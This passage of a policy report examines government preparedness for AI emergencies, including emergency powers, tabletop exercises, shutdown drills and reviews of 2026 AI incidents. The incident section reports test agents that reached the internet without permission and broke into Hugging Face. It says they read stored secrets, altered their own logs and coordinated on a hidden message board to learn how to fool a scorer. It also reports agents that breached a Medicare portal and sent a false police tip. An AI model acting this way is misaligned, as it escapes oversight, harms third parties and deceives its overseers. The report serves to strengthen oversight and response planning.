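In this version, the company voluntarily halts the model and secures its weights by Tuesday morning. Wasil and colleagues also want experts, who are harder to assemble because the only people both cleared and available may be the few at CAISI and the NSA who have been awake since Monday.

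The White House must decide how much to disclose in the public statement. If it names the cloud provider, customers may rush to move their data just when engineers need network traffic to be low. If it says nothing and the news leaks, people may believe the worst rumour. Officials could write most of the text now and leave blanks for the details.

Suppose the company refuses to stop. Its leaders say that the copy is harmless and that a rival is a month behind them. The FBI can still have the cloud records preserved, but it needs a suspected crime to do anything more forceful. On Monday night, agents can truthfully say that a hacker or a disloyal employee may have moved the weights, which could be enough for a warrant. That argument weakens as evidence grows that no person was involved, because criminal law is written for people. By Wednesday evening, the government might understand the escape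 quite well but still have no clear right to halt the model that caused it.

The result also depends on where the second server is. Singapore might help within hours, but if the copy had gone to a country on bad terms with Washington, the request could fail or reveal to a rival where to find a frontier model for free. Officials would have to decide, probably during Tuesday night, whether asking was worse than staying silent, and no public plan identifies who would make that decision.

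### How broad emergency powers should be

The case for new powers is strongest in the rows marked as gaps. Without a legal way to stop a model, officials will either wait or improvise. A court may strike down an improvised order when the company challenges it. The order may also be broader than necessary, because frightened people tend to use sweeping measures when they have no precise ones.

Overly broad emergency powers have a worse record than people might expect. By CNAS's count, presidents have declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act since 1976 and used IEEPA in 65 of them. IEEPA was meant for exceptional threats but has become an ordinary tool of foreign policy, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has outlasted seven presidents. A government that disliked a developer's politics, or wanted to silence a chatbot before an election, would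 be tempted to use a general power to shut down AI models. Officials could also do great damage by mistake, if a false alarm led them to withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals relied on.

Both dangers are smaller if more harmful orders require stronger evidence or more senior approval. Ordering a provider to keep its logs harms almost nobody, so a duty officer could do it based on a plausible report. Officials could need evidence that a particular server holds an escaped copy before ordering it disconnected, and a judge could review the order within three days. Withdrawing a model from all its users should require a decision by the president or prime minister and early approval from the legislature. CISA already works under limits of this kind, as it has to use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable".

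The trigger can vary in the same way. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of any event that weakens a claim in their "national security case", the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. This trigger is reasonably broad for notification but would be much too broad for a shutdown, because a disappointing test result can weaken a claim without putting anyone in danger.

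Narrow powers will miss some emergencies. For example, a company's leaders could use an obedient model to seize power without any copy leaving the building. Britain's 2004 act provides a general fallback for cases that nobody foresaw, with Parliament as the check, and the United States could write something similar. But legislators are least careful in the week after a disaster. Chatham House argues for drafting international crisis arrangements in advance and leaving them dormant until governments need them. The same approach would work for domestic powers. A legislature could debate a shutdown order while nothing is wrong, set its expiry date, and have companies and civil liberties groups argue over the wording before anyone has to sign it in an emergency.

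## Running tabletop exercises and reading their results

A government can have a plan, a legal power and a team, and still fail because its people have never practised using them together. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to test whether they can. Participants play officials and talk through their decisions in a scenario, and the organisers then write an after-action report on what happened and what should change. A single session may reveal that nobody knows who can have a rented server switched off, but even many sessions may not show how a real president's advisers would handle that problem.

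### Designing an exercise

American emergency planners use the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, or HSEEP. Its manual, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020), separates discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops, from operations-based ones, such as drills, in which people carry out the task. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* explains that departments are supposed to take on more complex exercises over several years, each building on the last.

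Planners begin with an objective and tie it to a capability that evaluators can assess. For the version of the January case in which the model copied itself to a rented server, a usable objective would be that, within an hour of the developer's call, players name the official who will ask the cloud provider to disconnect the server and the law that official would use if the provider refused. An evaluator can tell whether players did this, whereas "Prepare for rogue AI" is too vague to assess. Brian Donohue of Daylight Security told Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, that people who don't start with an objective end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable outcome.

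Each player speaks for one office and should get only the information that office would have. A facilitator keeps the discussion moving, and note-takers don't take part in it. In an AI exercise, somebody should also play the developer, which might be slow to share what it knows. If an expert immediately answers every technical question, the exercise leaves out one of the main difficulties, which is getting that information from the developer.

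New information, which exercise planners call an inject, arrives in stages. The planner writes a timeline beforehand and notes which decision each inject should force. For the rented server it might look like this:

- **Start:** The developer reports the copy. Who takes charge?
- **Two hours later:** The provider's lawyer wants a written order. Who signs it, and under what law?
- **Eight hours later:** Logs show a second copy in Singapore. Who calls, and what may they disclose?
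- **Ten hours later:** A newspaper has the story. Does the White House confirm it?

Some injects remove a person or resource the players rely on. One consultant quoted by Hurley has told players that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift, which is a good way to find out whether a deputy knows the job. An inject that only makes the news worse adds drama without testing anything.

Organisers must set the criteria for success before the exercise, or they will be tempted to call any lively discussion a success. Hurley cites industry advice to measure response time and whether the warning went through the right channels. American evaluators commonly rate each task on a four-step scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Note-takers should record who made each decision, when, and on what information, as well as every question that nobody in the room could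 answer.

Under HSEEP, the after-action report comes with an improvement plan, and officials are supposed to track each correction until it is complete. A problem is likely to turn up again in the next exercise if nobody is assigned to fix it by a set date.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" format

The largest published set of AI exercises comes from RAND, which adapted them from its nuclear exercises of the 1990s. Rich Girven of RAND, announcing the first after-action report, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition.

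Smith and colleagues describe the format in their report on the Robot Insurgency scenario. A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of their post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today.

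In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and advise the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process before reviewing their first decisions. Some sessions end with a discussion of what could have prevented the crisis or reduced the harm.

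A dedicated note-taker records the judgements that shaped the discussion, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks they thought someone should write. The notes include points that players only implied. RAND's analysts then compare notes from different runs.

The short format makes it easier to get senior people to take part and to repeat a scenario with different groups, but it also limits how far anyone can develop an idea. With 14 players, each would have less than nine minutes to speak even if there were no briefings. A session like this can show that players want a shutdown plan, but they would hardly have time to produce one.

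### Robot Insurgency

The four sessions of this scenario took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unattributed cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

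What players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- **China:** Players regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also stop Beijing from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI agent:** They wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread.

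A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask it for close technical cooperation in the same week. Waiting for better evidence also had a drawback, because players who feared more attacks leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. They therefore wanted a faster way to establish who was behind an attack.

That was part of the first of three capabilities players prioritised, the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly. They weren't sure whether the government should build this itself or rely on the AI companies, which employ most of the experts. The second was more resilient infrastructure, including secure communications and backup systems. The third was a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

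Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. This disagreement is more useful to a planner than the general wish for a communications plan, because somebody has to settle it before anyone can write the message.

The script produced some of these results. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so players naturally wanted to know it. Many players thought a rogue agent might be nearly impossible to stop, but in the script it had already spread around the world by the time they encountered it. The conflict between their preferred responses is more useful to planners because it came from the players' own reasoning about China, although the courses of action RAND had prepared may have influenced them.

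### What recurs in the other scenarios

*Two Moonshots* also depended on a fact that players couldn't check. In six runs summarised by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), players heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have already reached it and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

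In the *Cyber Surprise* exercise, China has an AI system that repairs software flaws so fast that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone companies, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players in the six sessions argued for sabotaging the system or for using their remaining access before they lost it. They were ready to escalate even though they didn't know whether China, an AI outside its operators' control or somebody else was behind the attacks.

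In *Viral Uplift*, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. In ten exercises with 119 participants, Shenk and colleagues found players divided over whether AI had strengthened an old threat or created a new kind.

Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) ran *Societal Warfare* seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In the exercise, China exploits Americans' anger about AI, including over lost jobs, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players could not tell protest, foreign influence and hacking apart in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without a clear channel to the federal government.

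Across these scenarios, players lacked reliable information about what an AI system could do or who was using it, and they wanted the government to be able to find out for itself. They also wanted closer arrangements with AI companies and plans written in advance.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND's note-takers look for missing capabilities and playbooks, so every report is bound to contain some. China is a suspect or a rival in at least four of the five scenarios, and some of the same people wrote several of the reports. RAND's synthesis on loss of control and its synthesis on economic and social effects (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) each cover 26 games. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so adding the totals may count some sessions twice. For the second synthesis, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the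 result. Before relying on a finding, planners should ask how many groups raised it without prompting.

### Exercises by the US government

Three exercises involving American officials or legislators had narrower subjects than RAND's series.

| Exercise | Players and format | Threat | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry, four hours | A cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | Future AI abilities, and misuse that breaches no computer system, such as help with a pathogen |
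| Army, April 2026 | 14 company executives with Army and defence leaders, half a day | An enemy's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can respond | Civilian services, and AI systems with no enemy behind them |
| House committees, July 2026 | Members of both parties against an AI agent, three moves | Chinese cyberattacks on American transport during a Taiwan crisis | Accidents, escaped models, biological threats and other attackers |

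CISA held its exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia with the FBI, the NSA and companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. Participants practised sharing information during an incident. A CISA official told CyberScoop that one aim was to agree on vocabulary with companies that were new to this work. That is a modest but sensible goal for a first meeting, because people who define "incident" differently will report different events.

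The agency kept the simulated incident secret, as is usual, and said only that it reflected "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024) describes the exercise as covering incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems.

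CISA promised a second exercise for companies that build AI into essential services. The blog post *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025) reports that this follow-up was held in San Francisco and that both exercises informed the playbook CISA published in January 2025. But CISA's announcement of the first exercise doesn't include response times or failed tasks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the playbook fixed what went wrong.

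The Army, by contrast, wanted to know which existing AI tools could help defend its networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes the companies as advising on where to invest. Several of them sell such tools, so they were unlikely to conclude that the Army should rely on AI less. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on, and none was a specific product, which eases that concern somewhat. The Army hopes to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and those trials would provide better evidence than the discussion.

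In RAND's format, the threat follows a script whatever the players do. The House game dealt with this weakness by using an AI agent to play Beijing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built the agent and trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that representatives had to weigh responses to attacks on American infrastructure.

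According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it also attacked the software and IT services that shippers depend on. In the last move, it attacked the data used to schedule and route cargo.

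An opponent that adapts can expose weaknesses a scriptwriter didn't think of, but the rules may favour the attacker. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who sees this before moving can put five on each of four targets and win all four. CSIS describes the agent as responding to the American moves, so part of its success may come from moving second. The length of the port disruption also comes from the game's model rather than from measuring real ports. CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, but nobody can check that against Beijing's plans. The safest lesson is that the members left commercial logistics software exposed, a weakness that real shippers and the military can now examine.

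As far as the public descriptions show, none of the three exercises asked players to deal with a model that had escaped by itself. AI companies may have practised this more. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. But the planning described in the story focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which doesn't test whether a company could stop a model.

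### Exercises in other countries

In tabletop exercises, European officials have faced a dangerous model from a company their own government had backed, a problem the American exercises mostly avoided. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed together. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

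In the scenario, criminals use a publicly funded model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers can pressure the developer, but doing so means admitting they backed the wrong company and harming a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appears. It has few safeguards and anyone can download it for free, so pressuring one company no longer helps.

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. Specific advice for the most exposed organisations seemed more useful to them than broad public warnings. RAND's wider European series, *Insights from the European Games*, covers 17 games between October 2025 and February 2026.

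Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. Because the exercise explored possible futures, it was better suited to choosing which threats to plan for than to testing who would respond in an emergency.

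Britain helped design the continental exercises through its AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the British government said it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials could adapt the FlowGPT scenario for Britain fairly cheaply by substituting its own ministries and laws.

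### What the results can support

Some findings need only one run of an exercise. If nobody in a group knows who can disconnect a class of robots, there may be a gap in the government's plans. The next step is to ask the responsible agency whether a plan exists, because players who have never worked in government may not know about it.

That is a real possibility in Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players in its four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups, with analysts filling 11 of the 12 places in the third exercise and current and former officials filling every place in the fourth.

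Claims about how officials would behave need far more evidence. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI, then added others recommended by invitees and its own experts. These participants probably take AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would, and they knew that nobody would die if they made a mistake. The readiness to escalate in Cyber Surprise is therefore hard to interpret, because real advisers might be more careful or more frightened.

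Showing that a new capability would help is even harder. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it changes the outcome. Suppose five of six groups with the capability avoid a confrontation with China, compared with three of six without it. If the capability made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 27% of the time. The organisers also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is reasonable when exploring a problem, but it makes comparisons between runs less reliable.

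Another weakness of the lists of desired capabilities is that players don't have to choose between items. They can ask for secure communications, backups for every essential service and a way to attack a rogue agent, all at once. The lists help identify capabilities to compare by other means, but frequent requests for a capability aren't evidence that it would perform well.

Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a policy problem or how they are related, because players' decisions and arguments help reveal the problem's structure. They say their list of capabilities reflects only what players raised and is not exhaustive.

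This is a good defence of the finding about China, because a planner can learn that two sensible responses exclude each other without knowing how often a cabinet would choose either. It doesn't support a claim that one capability is the most important, even if many players agree, because that depends on how much each capability would reduce the harm. Running more games doesn't remove this limit. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They found recurring patterns, such as the destabilising effect of AI races, but in a simulated world whose rules people wrote. They also judged the game effective at showing participants how complex AI governance is. Such training may be useful even when the findings are uncertain.

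Exercise results would be easier to judge if organisers published the script, the options they offered and the number of groups that raised each point. RAND publishes much of this, but as an outside organisation it can't assign corrections to agencies, so a government that uses its reports still has to write the improvement plan.

### Testing phones, powers and shutdowns

In a discussion, a player can say "we call the cloud provider" and the exercise continues. In a drill, someone has to find the number, reach a person at three in the morning and persuade them that the call is real. The results can be embarrassing, but they show how many minutes the response took and which tasks were completed, so officials can compare them with the next drill.

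A first drill for the scenario of the model on a rented server could test only phone contact. An organiser calls everyone on the contact list early on a Sunday, says clearly that it is an exercise, and records who answered and whether their deputies could act for them. In a second round, nobody may use ordinary phones or email. Players in one Robot Insurgency session pointed out that an agent that had spread that far would probably have compromised both.

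Legal powers are harder to drill, because officials can't compel a company just for practice. They can still give a government lawyer the facts of a scenario and two hours to draft an order ready to sign. Another lawyer, playing the developer's counsel, then tries to defeat it. If the first lawyer can't find a suitable law, officials learn about the gap before a real emergency.

A shutdown drill needs a willing cloud provider. Its engineers could place copies of a harmless program on a dozen isolated test machines, under several customer accounts, and give the response team the address of only one. Evaluators would measure how long the team took to find the others, whether it saved each machine's memory before switching it off, and how many copies it missed. They would know how many copies existed, which nobody would know in a real escape. The drill is worthwhile because a shutdown mechanism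 can look sound until someone uses it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a "kill switch" whose failure to stop a rogue agent forced a start-up to pause its testing.

A drill with a friendly provider shows little about how a hostile one would behave, and a harmless test program won't try to hide as a capable model might. Mistakes during a drill can also do damage, so organisers should keep the test machines away from live services, mark every message as part of the exercise and give one person the authority to stop it. Drills also cover less than discussions, which are better for finding gaps in planning, such as a failure to consider Singapore. It makes sense to hold the discussion first, write the missing procedure and then drill it.

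Some procedures can't reach the second stage because the government has chosen not to have the power they require. In September 2026, the British government rejected proposals for a last-resort power to shut down autonomous models in an emergency, the newspaper Al Bayan reported. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not simply switch AI off, and a spokesperson added that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing models elsewhere. That is true of a model running abroad, but if a copy were running in a British data centre, officials could still practise asking the owner to disconnect it and find out how long they would have to wait if the owner refused.

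## Checking the plans against real AI incidents

People in an exercise know that something is about to go wrong. In a real incident, the duty officer may be asleep, the developer may not have noticed anything, and the warning may go to an unmonitored inbox. Several AI incidents in 2026 left records detailed enough to compare with the plans. Officials and companies had to handle these incidents without a facilitator, but none of them killed anyone, which limits what planners can learn from them.

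### How to review an incident

The reviewer starts by finding the date, or preferably the hour, when each of these things happened:

1. The AI system first did something its developer had not intended.
2. Somebody at the company saw a sign of it.
3. Somebody at the company understood the sign.
4. The company told the victim or the government.
5. An official with the authority to act heard about it.
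6. Somebody took charge and did something.

The reviewer notes next to each date what the plan had assumed. The reviewer can also use the dates to separate three delays that are easy to confuse: how long the company took to find the incident, how long it took to report it, and how long officials took to pass the report on. Each delay needs a different remedy. For example, a law that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery can't help much if the company takes two months to discover the incident.

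*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, proposes questions for Congress that also suit this kind of review. The first are which internal rules set when staff must tell leaders, victims and the government, and whether anyone followed them. Others ask every frontier developer how often in the past year an internal model exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events were reported to any government body. Without those numbers, reviewers would know only about the incidents that became public.

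Hindsight makes early signs look obvious, so before blaming an engineer who dismissed an alert, the reviewer should find out how many similar alerts that month were harmless. Some dates are also more reliable than others. A date is fairly reliable if a company published it even though it made the company look bad, but the reviewer should keep a date from an unnamed source marked as "reported" until somebody confirms it.

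### Mythos: an early warning and an unexpected lead agency

Anthropic's Mythos model tested how officials respond when they learn of a dangerous ability before release. The situation resembled the biological scenario of Wasil and colleagues, but the ability was hacking. In April 2026, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about security before the release, according to Horizon. Bessent called in the chief executives of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model.

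The warning therefore arrived in time, but a contact list written that winter would probably have named CAISI or CISA as the recipient. Treasury took the lead instead, which makes sense in retrospect given its responsibility for the financial sector and Bessent's personal involvement.

Plans for testing models also assume that testers are allowed to talk to the developer. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report of 14 April that CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking ability while officials quietly worked around the president's ban on dealing with Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. If it is true, the government's best evidence about the model depended on officials working around a presidential order. Such a ban needs a written exception for safety testing.

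The executive order on voluntary testing followed on 2 June, seven weeks after that report. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a power that the order had not mentioned to bar Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving foreigners access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the block as a major escalation of the company's dispute with the administration. The government later lifted the controls.

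A planner who listed only emergency laws in a response plan would have missed export controls, which took two frontier models out of use within a day. The export-control order was about foreigners, but it cut off American customers too, presumably because the company could not sort its users by nationality overnight. Officials could draft an order in advance that gives the developer time to separate its customers, or exempts hospitals and security teams. It is less clear that such an order would stop a company from using a model that it keeps internal.

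### OpenAI's models leave their test environment

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is the best documented of the cases, because OpenAI, the victim and two outside research groups all published reports. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the press coverage of its technical report give these dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
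- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call decide that the test can continue.
- **5 July:** After an outage, the security team opens an incident, closes the weaknesses it knows about and lets testing resume.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents.
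- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible on 16 July, four days before the date in OpenAI's own account. They also said that Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, as Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reported. If so, the government heard of the attack before OpenAI told anyone that its agent was responsible.

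No agency publicly took command. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own servers, and OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible. A White House official said on 23 July that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring events, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

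This was largely a failure to escalate warnings inside the company. Some staff had seen the message board in late May, but OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. A developer's incident plan could require a test to stop after any unauthorised internet access until a named person restarts it. OpenAI dates the first such access to 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion. The rule would interrupt some harmless tests, but those interruptions would do much less harm than a break-in at another company.

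The agents also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, told Forlini that the agents had put much effort into altering the logs of their own actions. That is a practical reason to follow the October guidance on keeping logs that are hard to alter. Hugging Face also found that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its defence, as Covino and colleagues note. A response team should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand, because the model it turns to in an emergency may refuse to analyse an attack.

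### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after the July attack found an earlier case. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which give a rare view of how a warning moved through a government.

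OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company first told Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at the agency that received it saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and began to confirm the flaw after the weekend. The agency told Australia's national cyber security centre five days after the email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard after nine days.

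OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case. It says nobody's medical records were accessed, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network. But the first notice was wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had obtained any, but the later statement summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists them among the things the model retrieved. Officials should treat a developer's first account as provisional and ask when the next one will come.

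Albanese's department then led a taskforce with the cyber and AI agencies. The taskforce had the authority that the people reading the inbox lacked, but it began work after the urgent part was over. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the public inbox attracted hoaxes, so staff also had to tell real warnings from fake ones. Each government needs one contact address for AI incidents, with somebody on duty who can reach a minister's office, and developers need to have that address before they test a model with internet access.

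American agencies did little better, though the events were milder. In the autumn, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used login details found online to get public data from the Census Bureau and had posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. It had told the agencies about the summer's events only "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Researchers at the AI security firm Transluce also reported a failed attempt to hack the Education Department's site, which OpenAI was still investigating.

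### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department confirmed this and said it had processed none of them and that nobody had broken into its systems. The dates are less certain because MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts the applications between May and August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025.

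Anthropic found these and other cases in late September, during a review of old test records that began in July. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reported that the company told the State Department on Thursday 8 October. It told the Super Intelligence Force a day later. By then, the oldest application was more than four months old if the 2026 dates are right, or most were over a year old if PJ Media is right.

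The same review found a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July, a Claude model filled in a police web form with an invented sighting near the crime scene. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company believes the model was only producing sample text for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

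The Super Intelligence Force acted within a day, although it was five days old and had not yet held its first official meeting. It told companies that notifying victims and repairing the damage were "not optional", but did not name a penalty. Anthropic restricted some internet access during tests and described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

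These cases matter most for the early-warning system that the task force is designing. Its leaders have focused on late reports, but most of the time passed before Anthropic had anything to report. The same is true of the other incidents:

| Incident | Until the developer found it | Until it told somebody outside | Until senior officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days after the break-in | 2 more days | At most 2 more days |
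| Australian portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days | 9 more days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 more days | 2 more days |
| Visa forms of August, if 2026 | About 3 to 9 weeks | About 1 to 2 more weeks | 1 more day |

A requirement to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would have saved about 26 days in the Australian case and 6 in the Philadelphia case. If developers had instead taken no more than a week to check the records of every test with internet access, and had recognised the incidents in them, they could have saved up to 47 days in the Australian case and 65 in the Philadelphia case. The early-warning system should therefore set a deadline for checking test records as well as one for reporting incidents.

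OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At that scale, software has to do most of the searching, and it misses some incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, missed a batch that included a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office rightly asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs.

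### What the scenario writers had foreseen

The planners anticipated the setting of the July attack. Wasil and colleagues set their loss-of-control scenario inside a company, where staff saw alarming signs but leaders carried on. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the June executive order's testing scheme would not have covered it. Covino and colleagues want that scheme to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. Eight months before the attack, O'Brien and colleagues had also imagined a hacking agent escaping during a test, though their agent belonged to an intelligence agency.

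The agents' motive was much pettier than those in the scenarios. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which the agents expected to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. News accounts often said instead that the agents wanted the answers themselves.

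Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Inspectors could therefore ask a developer which of its tests may have no solution and watch those most closely.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario had rogue agents that did not communicate with each other. In the July attack, about 700 agents shared what they found and divided up the work, though they sometimes got in each other's way. A response plan that relies on finding and stopping one agent is therefore out of date.

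Scenarios tend to threaten power grids and hospitals, but the agents in the real incidents turned up at a police tip line, a visa form and a health statistics portal, whose staff had no reason to expect them. The incidents also came to light in batches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was handling them in order of severity, which is reasonable but means that the company decides what counts as severe. I think a scenario with thirty incidents at once, only one of them serious, would now test a duty officer better than another takeover scenario.

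### How much small incidents can show

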